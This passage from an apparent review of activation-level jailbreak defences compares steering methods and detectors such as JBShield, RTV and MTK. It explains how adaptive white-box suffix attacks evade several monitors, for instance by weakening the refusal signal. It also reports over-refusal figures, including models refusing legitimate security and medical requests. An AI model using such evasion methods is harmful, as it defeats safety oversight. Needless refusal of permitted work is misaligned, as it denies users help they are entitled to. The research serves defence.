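| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 | 48.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Constant push | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Conditional steering | 73.0 | 76.4 | 0 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98.1 | 79.2 | 79 | 48.5 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the protection that the constant push gave, with little loss of performance on these benchmarks. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped only 63 per cent of requests written in a cipher.

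These results do not show whether AlphaSteer or AdaSteer is better. The studies share three authors and several attack names, but their attack prompts evidently differ in strength. Without a defence, Qwen resisted the role-play attack AIM 92 per cent of the time in the AdaSteer study and 25 per cent in the AlphaSteer study. The later *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets the steering strength separately for each token and reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models. In its tests, AlphaSteer did especially poorly on Qwen2.5 7B, the model on which the AlphaSteer study had reported almost no loss.

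### Sparse-autoencoder features

Steering along a sparse autoencoder's features (the directions in its dictionary) seemed more precise. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They chose one that reliably caused refusals and held it at a fixed high value.

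| Measure (%) | No steering | Value 10 | Value 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The steered model scored lower on the tests because it gave more wrong answers. The team found no refusals on those tests, so over-refusal does not explain the drop. On the multiple-choice questions, the model also became much more likely to pick option C. Holding a feature for philosophy at a high value reduced scores too, in some cases by more than the refusal feature did. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that this way of steering causes the problem, rather than refusal itself.

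Selecting features more carefully has since reduced the damage. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compare the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak wrapped around it. They average each feature over the request's tokens in both prompts, then subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one. They discard features whose differences are inconsistent and move the rest back toward their plain-prompt values. Effective protection often required changing tens or hundreds of features.

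Across four models, this method gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than adding an ordinary difference-of-means vector. The advantage held for attacks that reword the request, although the team had selected the features using only five wrapper attacks. Stronger steering still made the models worse at following instructions. Without matching tokens and filtering features, the method made the models safe but largely useless.

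Once the defender has fixed the features and the strength, all these changes add up to a single vector v, and the defender no longer needs the autoencoder. The method is therefore still a constant push, h′ = h + v. Its results suggest that the earlier losses came partly from poorly chosen vectors, and that a defender can reduce them without making the push depend on the request.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that steering has to weaken the harmful continuation as well as strengthen refusal. Their method first lets the model begin an answer and finds the features that most support what it wrote. It then restarts the answer, sets those features to zero throughout, and strengthens a fixed set of refusal features over the first few tokens. A gate can restrict the intervention to prompts whose features resemble those of harmful requests.

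They tested it on Qwen3.5 4B with 900 harmful requests in plausible disguises, such as a film-maker's question about crowdfunding that was really about money laundering. "Collapsed" means the output was degenerate text.

| Method | Harmful (%) | Refused (%) | Collapsed (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' approach | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 |
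| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 |

Suppressing only the harmful features mostly produced safe answers that were not refusals, while strengthening only refusal left many answers harmful. The harmful rate without steering was high partly because the team revised the prompts until this model answered them. The model was also a base model, so REINS may have created refusals where there was little latent refusal to recover.

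### Reading harm and causing refusal

A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly and still be a poor choice for steering. Suppose harmful activations are near (5, 5) and harmless ones near (1, 1), but refusal depends only on the first number. A probe on the second number would be accurate, but increasing that number would not make the model refuse. Steering can also fail when the harmfulness signal is already strong and the jailbreak acts on a later step, because strengthening the signal does not correct that step.

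Kwon found such a gap in Qwen2.5 1.5B. A probe detected harm in plain prompts with an AUROC of 0.996, but adding the harmfulness direction restored fewer than half of the refusals that a prefill attack had removed. Kwon also looked for a direction representing the decision to refuse rather than harm. No single direction predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.73, and none could steer it, but a probe on the whole activation reached about 0.85. This suggests that the decision is spread over several directions, although one direction was enough in another small model, SmolLM2.

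The evidence for multiple directions is stronger for recognising when to refuse than for producing the refusal. In Sheng and colleagues' test, adding one vector made three models refuse nearly every jailbreak. This agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that many different refusal vectors have similar effects when added. Deciding which requests to steer is harder. AdaSteer needed a second reading to protect harmless requests, and AlphaSteer uses a matrix rather than a single vector. HARC's fine-tuning also treats harmfulness and refusal as separate signals.

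### Steering compared with halting

A steered model can explain what it is declining to do, whereas a system that halts the answer usually returns a fixed message. In Borah and colleagues' example, a jailbreak asked for a novel about a president with an addiction, and the steered model replied that it could not write a novel depicting illegal substances. This is more informative than a stock refusal but arguably too cautious, since many novels depict drug use. Steering does not always produce a specific reply. In AlphaSteer's published example, the steered model answered a request for code to run a fraudulent online shop with only "I can't help with that."

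Halting ends the output once the detector fires, whereas steering lets the model keep writing. If the steering is too weak, the answer can still be harmful, as happened with about a quarter of the REINS prompts. Steering too strongly can produce nonsense, which an evaluation may count as safe. In the REINS study, the approach taken from O'Brien and colleagues reduced harmful answers by 25 percentage points, but 19 per cent of its outputs were degenerate.

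On harmless requests, mistakes made by steering can also be harder for users to notice than those made by a detector. If a detector wrongly halts an answer, the user sees the refusal and can rephrase the question. A wrongly steered model may instead give a fluent but incorrect answer, as Phi-3 Mini did on the knowledge and mathematics tests, with no sign that a safety measure caused the error.

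## How the defences hold up against attackers who know them

Most of the results so far come from stored jailbreak prompts, which people wrote or optimised to defeat a model without the defence under test, so the prompts are not designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, designs new prompts against it and discards the ones it catches. A high detection rate on stored prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will work against adaptive attackers.

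### What an attacker may know

An attacker who sees only outputs can send a request, read the reply and reword the request. Blocked requests usually get a stock message, so even this attacker learns something about the detector. An attacker who also sees the detector's score learns whether each change made detection more or less likely, even before any attempt has succeeded. An attacker with white-box access, meaning all the weights of the model and the detector, can calculate how a change to the prompt would affect both the answer and the score.

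White-box tests show how a defence performs in the worst case. They matter little when someone runs an open model on their own computer, because that person can switch the detector off. They are more relevant to a company that serves an open model with a published defence, since an attacker can prepare prompts on a private copy and then send them to the company.

### Counting evasive success

An attack on a monitored model has to obtain a harmful answer without raising an alarm. The share of harmful requests for which it does both is its evasive success. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, estimate it as:

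evasive success = attack success rate × (1 − true-positive rate)

In a test of HiddenDetect, which looks for refusal words in the model's middle layers, 81 per cent of attacks on Llama 2 7B obtained harmful answers and the detector flagged 4 per cent of the prompts. Multiplying the attack success rate by the share of prompts not flagged gives an evasive success of 0.81 × 0.96 = 0.78.

The multiplication assumes that flagged and unflagged prompts are equally likely to produce harmful answers. This hardly matters for HiddenDetect, because it missed nearly every prompt and the true figure must be between 77 and 81 per cent. It matters more for a detector that catches more prompts. If 72 per cent of attacks succeed and the detector flags 76 per cent of the prompts, multiplying gives 17 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 24 per cent.

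### Four detectors under informed attack

Zhang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect and three other detectors. SaP learns a bounded region of safe activations and flags prompts that fall outside it. HSF applies a small neural network to the last few prompt tokens at the final layer. GradSafe compares the model's gradients with those produced by known harmful prompts. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5 per cent of harmless prompts, then used white-box access to optimise suffix attacks against each detector. The table gives percentages and includes MTK, their own detector.

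| Detector | Ordinary suffixes flagged, Llama 2 | Adaptive suffixes flagged, Llama 2 | Evasive success, Llama 2 | Adaptive suffixes flagged, Vicuna | Evasive success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83 | 4 | 78 | 0 | 90 |
| SaP | 73 | 0 | 62 | 0 | 92 |
| HSF | 38 | 28 | 48 | 0 | 90 |
| GradSafe | 71 | 12 | 50 | 0 | 81 |
| MTK | 95 | 76 | 17 | 85 | 13 |

HiddenDetect, SaP and GradSafe worked fairly well against ordinary suffixes but failed almost completely against adaptive ones. HSF was already weak on Llama 2 before the attack was adapted, so less of its poor result on that model is due to adaptation.

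The team blames single-layer inspection, but HiddenDetect adds up its readings over a range of layers. A better explanation may be that an attacker only has to weaken the model's refusal signal, which both helps to jailbreak the model and makes the prompt look safe to HiddenDetect.

### JBShield's two conditions

JBShield flags a prompt only if it shows signs of both harm and a jailbreak. Its developers reported that adaptive suffix attacks on Llama 3 8B never succeeded. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found no detailed description of those attacks and no public code for them, so they designed their own attack and tested it on 100 HarmBench requests.

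In the strongest of the five main configurations, every attack prompt scored above JBShield's threshold for a jailbreak but below its threshold for harm. JBShield flags a prompt only if it exceeds both thresholds, so it flagged none of them. The attack succeeded on 47 of the 88 requests for which it produced a prompt (53.4 per cent), out of an original 100 requests.

Giving JBShield new calibration data did not fix the problem. Derya and Sunar recalibrated it with between 10 and 50 examples of each type of prompt and reran the attack each time. The attack's success rate ranged from 43.6 to 64.1 per cent and was highest with 40 examples.

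JBShield also has a steering component, which strengthens the harm concept or weakens the jailbreak concept in the model's activations when it detects either one. Steering works separately from the detector, so it could still act on these prompts even though the detector had failed completely. It lowered the attack success rate from 53.4 to 30.7 per cent, or to 38.0 per cent in the recalibrated version that did worst. But Derya and Sunar designed the attack to evade the detector, and one designed against the steering might do better.

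### RTV, the proposed replacement

Derya and Sunar propose a different detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five prompt tokens, which gives 15 readings. It then checks whether these readings form a pattern typical of plain harmless requests or of plain harmful ones. The distance from each group is:

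d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the set of 15 readings, μ is the group's average for each reading, and Σ describes how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. If the readings varied independently, d would combine how many standard deviations each one is from its average. For example, if two readings were each two standard deviations away and the rest were at their averages, d would be √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8.

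RTV takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt if it exceeds a threshold, which is set so that about 5 per cent of ordinary prompts are flagged. A plain harmful request resembles the harmful group, so RTV lets it through and leaves the model to refuse it. A jailbreak should resemble neither group, so RTV should flag it. The median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful requests and 7.1 for the prompts that had defeated JBShield's detector. RTV flagged all 164 of those prompts.

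They then attacked RTV with white-box access. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed an average of 514.5 optimisation steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. That average includes many failed attempts that ran to the limit of 600 steps. The successful attempts took 181 steps on average, less than five times as many as the attack on JBShield. The extra computation falls on the attacker, since RTV adds very little for the defender.

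The worst case may be higher than seven per cent, because the adaptive attacks could only add a suffix. On stored prompts, RTV flagged only 58 per cent of PAIR's paraphrases and 72 per cent of AutoDAN's role-play prompts, although nobody had designed these to evade it. Some of the prompts it missed may not have produced harmful answers, but an attacker who sees only outputs might still do better with fluent text than the white-box attacker did with suffixes. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama 3 8B and chose the three layers for that model. They acknowledge that Bailey and colleagues had already shown that informed attackers can defeat other activation monitors, including some that use the same kind of distance.

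### Comparing a prompt with its neighbours at every layer

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), follows a prompt through all the model's layers:

1. Store the activations of the last prompt token, at every layer, for 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts.
2. For a new prompt, rank all 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by how close their activations are to its own.
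3. Average the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, which gives one number per layer.
4. Flag the prompt if this sequence of numbers is unusual for a harmless prompt.

If the ten nearest neighbours are all harmless, they have ranks 1 to 10, and the average is 5.5. If 20 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless ones have ranks 21 to 30, and the average is 25.5. The last step uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds unusual cases by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. MTK trains it only on harmless prompts, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

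AutoDAN prompts tended to be closest to harmful requests in the middle layers and to move towards harmless ones in deeper layers. This suggests that the last token can carry signs of harm in the middle layers even if they later fade. A detector that reads only the deepest layers would miss them. Across ten stored attacks and four models, MTK's average AUROC was 0.94.

MTK also did much better than the other four detectors under adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of the attack on Llama 2 at nine settings each, and estimated evasive success never exceeded 19 per cent. The average detection rate they report, 85 per cent, is less informative because it includes settings in which the attack obtained no harmful answers, as happened at six of the nine settings for one version.

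MTK is hard to attack partly because it uses ranks, which change in jumps. An attacker cannot calculate how a small change to the prompt would affect the score, and has to optimise an approximation instead. Attacks using three such approximations seldom found prompts that evade MTK, but this does not show that such prompts are rare. Zhang and colleagues accept that a future attack might keep a prompt close to harmless ones at every layer.

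MTK flagged only 2 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, which is promising, but a quarter of its harmless reference prompts came from the same benchmark, so the result may be optimistic. Detection depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept. MTK caught 93 per cent of ordinary suffix attacks at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, 74 per cent at 1 per cent and only 19 per cent at 0.1 per cent.

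The figures for both new detectors, RTV and MTK, come from their developers. JBShield's developers also reported strong results against adaptive attacks, but another team found the weakness when it tested the defence, which is a reason for caution about the new figures.

### Does hiding the signal destroy the request?

SALO, a detector built by Hu and colleagues, scans the whole prompt for local signs of refusal. They argue that an attacker cannot suppress these signs without also erasing the prompt's harmful meaning, which would defeat the purpose of the attack. They tested this claim with a white-box suffix attack on Qwen2.5 7B, using 70 requests from AdvBench.

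| Attack | Flagged (%) | Harmful answers (%) | Harmful and not flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suffix | 98.6 | 25.7 | 1.4 |
| Suffix designed to evade SALO | 84.3 | 7.0 | 1.4 |

The adaptive attack evaded SALO more often but produced fewer harmful answers. In one case, a request about manipulating financial markets got past the detector, but the model replied with confused remarks about pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Only one adaptive prompt both evaded SALO and produced an answer the team counted as harmful. It asked for a review of a product the writer had never used, which is dishonest but poses little danger.

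This is weak support for the claim because the attack prioritised evasion over obtaining a harmful answer and ran for only 50 steps, compared with up to 600 in the test of RTV. Such an attack would likely produce a low rate of harmful answers even if evasion did not damage the request.

The individual counts do not support the claim that evading SALO destroys the request either. The percentages correspond to one harmful answer from the 11 prompts that evaded SALO (9 per cent) and about four from the 59 that it flagged (7 per cent). If evasion destroyed the request, the prompts that evaded SALO should have obtained harmful answers clearly less often, though the numbers are too small to be sure. A suffix cannot alter activations at the request, so SALO's score must have fallen because of the later tokens, and any harmfulness signal at the request survived.

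Results for other detectors contradict the claim more directly. Attacks that reduced HiddenDetect's detection rate to almost zero still obtained harmful answers to 81 per cent of requests on Llama 2 and 90 per cent on Vicuna. Derya and Sunar also tried an attack that lowered only JBShield's harm reading, without separately trying to weaken refusal. It obtained harmful answers to 47 of 100 requests, as many as their final attack. In the test of RTV, every prompt that evaded the detector also obtained a harmful answer.

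In one version of the attack on MTK, giving evasion much more weight cut the detection rate from 80 to 29 per cent, but attack success also fell, from 62 to 21 per cent. The estimated share of attacks that both succeeded and escaped detection rose only from 12 to 15 per cent. In another version, attack success stayed above 50 per cent and MTK flagged at least 71 per cent of the prompts at every setting.

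Evading detection therefore makes jailbreaking harder only with some detectors. Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between jailbreaking the model and avoiding detection. The attack has to weaken refusal to jailbreak the model, but doing so moves the readings away from those of a harmless prompt, which makes the attack easier to detect. They suspect that the seven successful attacks involved requests that the model already represented as fairly harmless. HiddenDetect creates no such conflict, and JBShield detects a sign of harm that apparently does not have to be present for the model to answer.

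### Defences that act during the answer

All these detectors read the prompt. The response-time probe reads the start of the answer, but the errors in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* make its figures for that probe unusable. The paper's theoretical argument also applies to conditional steering, which an attack could keep switched off by making a single layer's activations look harmless.

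In their main tests, SafeProbing, Any-Depth Alignment, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer achieved high success rates against standard attacks, so those rates are not comparable with the adaptive results here. Checking the answer as the model writes it could make evasion harder. If, as Zhao and colleagues argue, the model's internal signal of harm persists throughout generation, an attacker would have to hide it at every check. The attacker also chooses only the prompt and has less direct control over the answer. Measuring how much checking the answer helps would require an attack designed to evade the checks.

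### Training the model to treat a jailbreak as a plain request

A defender can also change the model so that jailbreaks have less effect on it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, fine-tune a model on pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The two versions usually end in about six identical tokens, which include the assistant header and, in reasoning models, the tokens that open the reasoning. Training minimises:

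loss = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖h_trained(jailbreak) − h_original(plain)‖²

The method (ACT) trains the model to match its internal state after a jailbreak to the original model's state after the plain request. If the original model refuses the plain request, the trained one should refuse the jailbreak. ACT targets the tokens where Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play weakens refusal and where Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes take effect. It needs only about 100 pairs per model, and 100 harmless prompts to limit side effects.

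For comparison, the team trained other copies of each model on the same pairs to reproduce the original model's full reasoning and answer to the plain request. They tested both methods with stored jailbreaks and with an adaptive attacker, a second language model trained separately against each defended model. The attacker learned from the target's answers and their harmfulness scores, without access to the target's weights. It had 40 attempts at each request and needed only one success. The team had not trained the defended models against such an attacker.

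The table gives attack success rates in per cent, for stored jailbreaks and then for the adaptive attacker.

| Model | No defence | Output training | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 → 94 | 0 → 1 | 5 → 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63 → 100 | 18 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63 → 100 | 51 → 36 | 2 → 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74 → 88 | 14 → 57 | 11 → 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30 → 97 | 0 → 15 | 1 → 0 |

Tests on stored prompts can greatly overstate how well a model resists attack. Without a defence, GPT-OSS-20B resisted 88 per cent of stored prompts but only 6 per cent of requests under adaptive attack, partly because the adaptive attacker had so many attempts. ACT did at least as well as output training against the adaptive attacker on every model, but a third of requests still succeeded against it on Gemma.

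The adaptive attacker sometimes missed attacks that would have worked. On Qwen3 1.7B with output training, it succeeded only 36 per cent of the time despite its 40 attempts, while stored jailbreaks succeeded 51 per cent of the time. An attacker that learns from scores also gets little guidance when nearly every attempt scores low. The zeros for ACT may therefore partly reflect the attacker's limits.

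ACT also made the models much more resistant to forced openings. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had concluded that it should comply. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98 per cent of these jailbreaks, while most of the models with output training lost their resistance. On Qwen3 8B, the team also forced the first sentence of a compliant answer, and the ACT model refused all 82 prompts. With ACT, the refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning begins and to remain available afterwards.

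Much of this effect lies along one direction in Qwen3 8B's activations. To find it, the team subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's at the shared tokens and averaged the differences. Adding this direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks. At moderate strengths the model refused almost no harmless prompts, but at the highest it refused about 21 per cent. Subtracting the direction from the trained model made it comply with jailbreaks again. The effect was as clear in Qwen3 1.7B but only partial in the other three models. Someone who controls a model's weights can therefore undo the protection, as with HARC's fine-tuning.

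ACT lowered scores on the MMLU general-knowledge test by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points. It was also much less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is asked to process. With eight attempts per example, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 37 per cent of cases on GPT-OSS-20B and in nearly all on Gemma. Shah and colleagues did not test white-box attacks on the prompt and acknowledge that these might still succeed.

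## What the defences cost users and operators

A defence runs on every request, and most requests to a public chat service are harmless, so its drawbacks mostly affect ordinary users. Some get needless refusals, and others get slower or worse answers. The operator pays for extra computing and may need access to parts of the model that commercial services do not expose.

### Refusals of harmless requests

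Most of the studies measure over-refusal on XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts include a question about how best to steal a car in the video game GTA 4. SafeProbing's trained version refused 18 of them (7 per cent) on Qwen2.5 7B and 11 on Mistral 7B. Zhao and colleagues compared it with two other detectors. Backtranslation, which has the model reconstruct the request from its own answer and then judges the reconstructed request, refused 37 on Qwen and 57 on Mistral. RobustAligned, which deletes random parts of the prompt and checks how the model responds, refused 165 on Qwen and 193 on Mistral.

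Zhang and colleagues report in Any-Depth Alignment that the header probe flagged 0.4 per cent of the XSTest prompts on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 6.2 per cent for the rethinking variant and 20.6 per cent when the model was asked whether its answer was harmful. Gemma refused 14.0 per cent without any defence, and a detector cannot undo those refusals, so users would still see about 14 per cent of these prompts refused with the header probe.

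Percentages from different studies are hard to compare, even for an undefended model. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six open models, using GPT-4o mini as the grader. Without a defence, the Gemma model fully refused 6.4 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts. In the AlphaSteer study, the same model failed to answer 18.0 per cent. The lower figure excludes partial refusals, which probably explains some of the gap.

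### Test prompts and everyday requests

SALO's threshold flags 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. XSTest should overstate false alarms in everyday use, because few everyday requests resemble harmful ones as closely as these prompts do. Hu and colleagues make this argument and expect a negligible rate on ordinary traffic, but they do not measure it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of request, taking the everyday ones from Open Assistant, a collection of real user questions. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that were fully refused, first on XSTest and then on Open Assistant. In Self-Defend, a model examines the request before answering. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

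| Defence | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 / 2.8 | 4.8 / 1.6 | 8.0 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 2.0 |
| Self-Defend | 53.2 / 14.6 | 17.2 / 4.4 | 52.4 / 36.6 | 80.8 / 67.7 |
| Perplexity filter | 16.8 / 44.5 | 18.0 / 42.9 | 18.4 / 43.3 | 11.6 / 43.3 |

As expected, Self-Defend refused a smaller share of everyday questions than of XSTest prompts on five of the six models. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it refused 29.9 per cent of the everyday questions and 21.6 per cent of the XSTest prompts. The perplexity filter refused a larger share of everyday questions than of XSTest prompts on all six models, perhaps because real questions contain typing errors and fragments, while XSTest prompts are clean sentences. The study still recommends this filter as a default for general assistants because it hardly affected benchmark scores. With the same settings, an assistant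 using the filter could refuse more than 40 per cent of ordinary questions.

Safety classifiers can also raise false alarms on ordinary material, even when they flag few XSTest prompts. In the Any-Depth Alignment test, Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.3 per cent of the XSTest prompts but 13.2 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU.

### Medicine, science and security

Many studies check for side effects with school mathematics or programming problems, which contain little that a detector could mistake for harm. A doctor asking about overdoses or an engineer analysing malware is much more likely to trigger a detector, so standard benchmarks may understate the side effects for these users.

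Zhang, Chen and colleagues found such a difference for an older version of Llama Guard. When it checked the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed at 48 per cent on mathematics questions but fell from 53 to 15 per cent on health and from 31 to 9 per cent on law. The study does not separate blocked answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear how much of these drops came from over-refusal. Errors in extracting the chosen option from the text could also lower the scores.

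In security work, harmful requests are especially hard to tell from legitimate ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's activation probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They point out that such requests closely resemble common and valuable questions from defenders, and look somewhat like everyday programming requests.

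In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured refusals on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024, with no added defence, refused 12.2 per cent of the prompts, counting vague answers that left out the useful details. The rate was 34.3 per cent for malware analysis and 43.8 per cent for system hardening (making a system harder to attack). Newer models may behave differently, but a defence that strengthens refusal could make the problem worse for any model that already tends to refuse these requests.

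### What triggers a needless refusal

In the competition data, the models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the others. The prompts with these words may also have involved more sensitive tasks, so the words alone may not explain the difference. A classifier given only explicit features for attack terms and authorisation predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.572, while one given embeddings of the whole prompt reached 0.827.

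The models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that described the work as authorised and 11.6 per cent of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues then rephrased refused prompts to remove this claim, and the rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. Some of this drop may be chance, since a model sometimes answers a refused prompt on a second attempt. The models may have learned to refuse prompts with such claims because jailbreaks often include them.

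Safety training can also link refusal to harmless parts of a harmful request. To test this, Xue, Qi and colleagues (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training requests while keeping as much of the rest as possible. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving them legally. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6 per cent of these harmless versions before safety training and 71.4 per cent afterwards, even though the training also rewarded helpful answers to other requests. When the team reworded the harmless versions so loosely that many details disappeared, the trained model refused 45.4 per cent of them.

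In a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals, the harmless questions it refused also had activations closer to these harmless versions than the questions it answered did. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the model refuses requests that resemble its refusal training, whether or not they are harmful.

Training on helpful answers to the harmless versions reduced the problem. With 248 such examples instead of about 22,000 ordinary ones, the Llama 3 model refused 21.1 per cent of everyday questions, down from 57.2 per cent, but it complied with 8.0 per cent of one set of harmful requests, up from 1.4 per cent. Xue and colleagues did not test defences that act during generation, but SafeDecoding also trains its expert model on refusals alone, so that model could learn similar associations.

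### Rare harm and many false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with a true-positive rate of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent produces:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.10 = 99,990

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. Raising the true-positive rate hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add just one true alarm. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent, far below the rates at which most of these studies report detection. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the service would still get about 1,000 false alarms, and MTK caught only 19 per cent of ordinary suffix attacks at that rate.

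One practical answer is to let a cheap detector decide which requests deserve a second check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this kind from the AI company Anthropic. A linear probe reads Claude's activations as the model writes. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

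final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent. Per million requests, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so at most 0.05 per cent of traffic was wrongly flagged.

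This is much better evidence about false alarms in everyday use than an XSTest score, but the system screens only for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector for every kind of harm would face many more borderline requests. The team also found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may get more false alarms than the average user.

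An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. Most of the drop to 0.05 per cent must have come from differences between the samples or from changes other than the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the earlier design flagged only 0.073 per cent.

Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model. They accept the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and consult the language model only for scores in between, about 8 per cent of cases. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide.

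### Choosing a threshold

SafeProbing's untrained version refuses more harmless prompts as its protection against jailbreaks increases. The table shows its average defence success rate against three jailbreaks alongside the number of harmless XSTest prompts it refused.

| Threshold | Qwen: attacks stopped (%) | Qwen: harmless prompts refused | Mistral: attacks stopped (%) | Mistral: harmless prompts refused |
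|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 75.1 | 10 | 69.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 84.7 | 15 | 80.4 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 90.3 | 23 | 87.4 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 93.1 | 38 | 93.1 | 51 |

On Qwen, moving from 1.0 to 1.5 stops another 9.6 per cent of attacks and refuses five more harmless prompts. Moving from 2.0 to 2.5 stops only another 2.8 per cent and refuses 15 more. A higher threshold is worthwhile if:

extra harmful answers stopped × cost of each > extra false alarms × cost of each

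In the service with 100 harmful requests per million, the last step on Qwen would stop about three more harmful answers. If all harmless requests resembled those in XSTest, it would also refuse another 6 per cent of them, or roughly 60,000. Even if the rate on everyday requests were a hundred times lower, the service would refuse 600 more. That may be acceptable if the detector is meant to catch weapons instructions, but not if it is meant to catch rude jokes.

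Checking an answer repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If each check had an independent false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 15 checks would stop about 1.5 per cent of harmless answers and 60 checks about 5.8 per cent. Neighbouring checks cover much the same text, so the real increase is probably smaller.

Averaging scores over several tokens can prevent a single odd token from stopping an answer. Kramár and colleagues describe a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest score:

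averageₜ = 0.5 × scoreₜ + 0.5 × averageₜ₋₁

If the moving average starts at zero, scores of 0, 8 and 0 give averages of 0, 4 and 2, while scores of 8, 8 and 8 give 4, 6 and 7. With a threshold of 5, the single high score doesn't trigger an alarm, but the sustained high scores trigger one at the second token. Cunningham and colleagues also use a moving average. In their tests, training the probe on averaged scores lowered the attack success rate at the same refusal rate.

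### Harm shown before the halt

If a service displays an answer while the model is writing it, the user can read part of the answer before a detector stops it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for Any-Depth Alignment.

The threshold affects how much of a harmful answer the user sees before the defence stops it. In SafeProbing's example of a table about hacking databases, the loss was 4.14 after the title, 1.85 after the first instruction and 0.37 after the third. With checks at those points, a threshold of 2.0 would stop the answer after the first instruction, but a threshold of 1.5 would stop it only after the third.

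An operator can keep users from seeing text that fails a check by holding back each stretch until it passes. If the model takes 25 milliseconds per token and the software checks the text once every 25 tokens, the user waits about 0.6 seconds longer for the first words.

### Answer quality and delay

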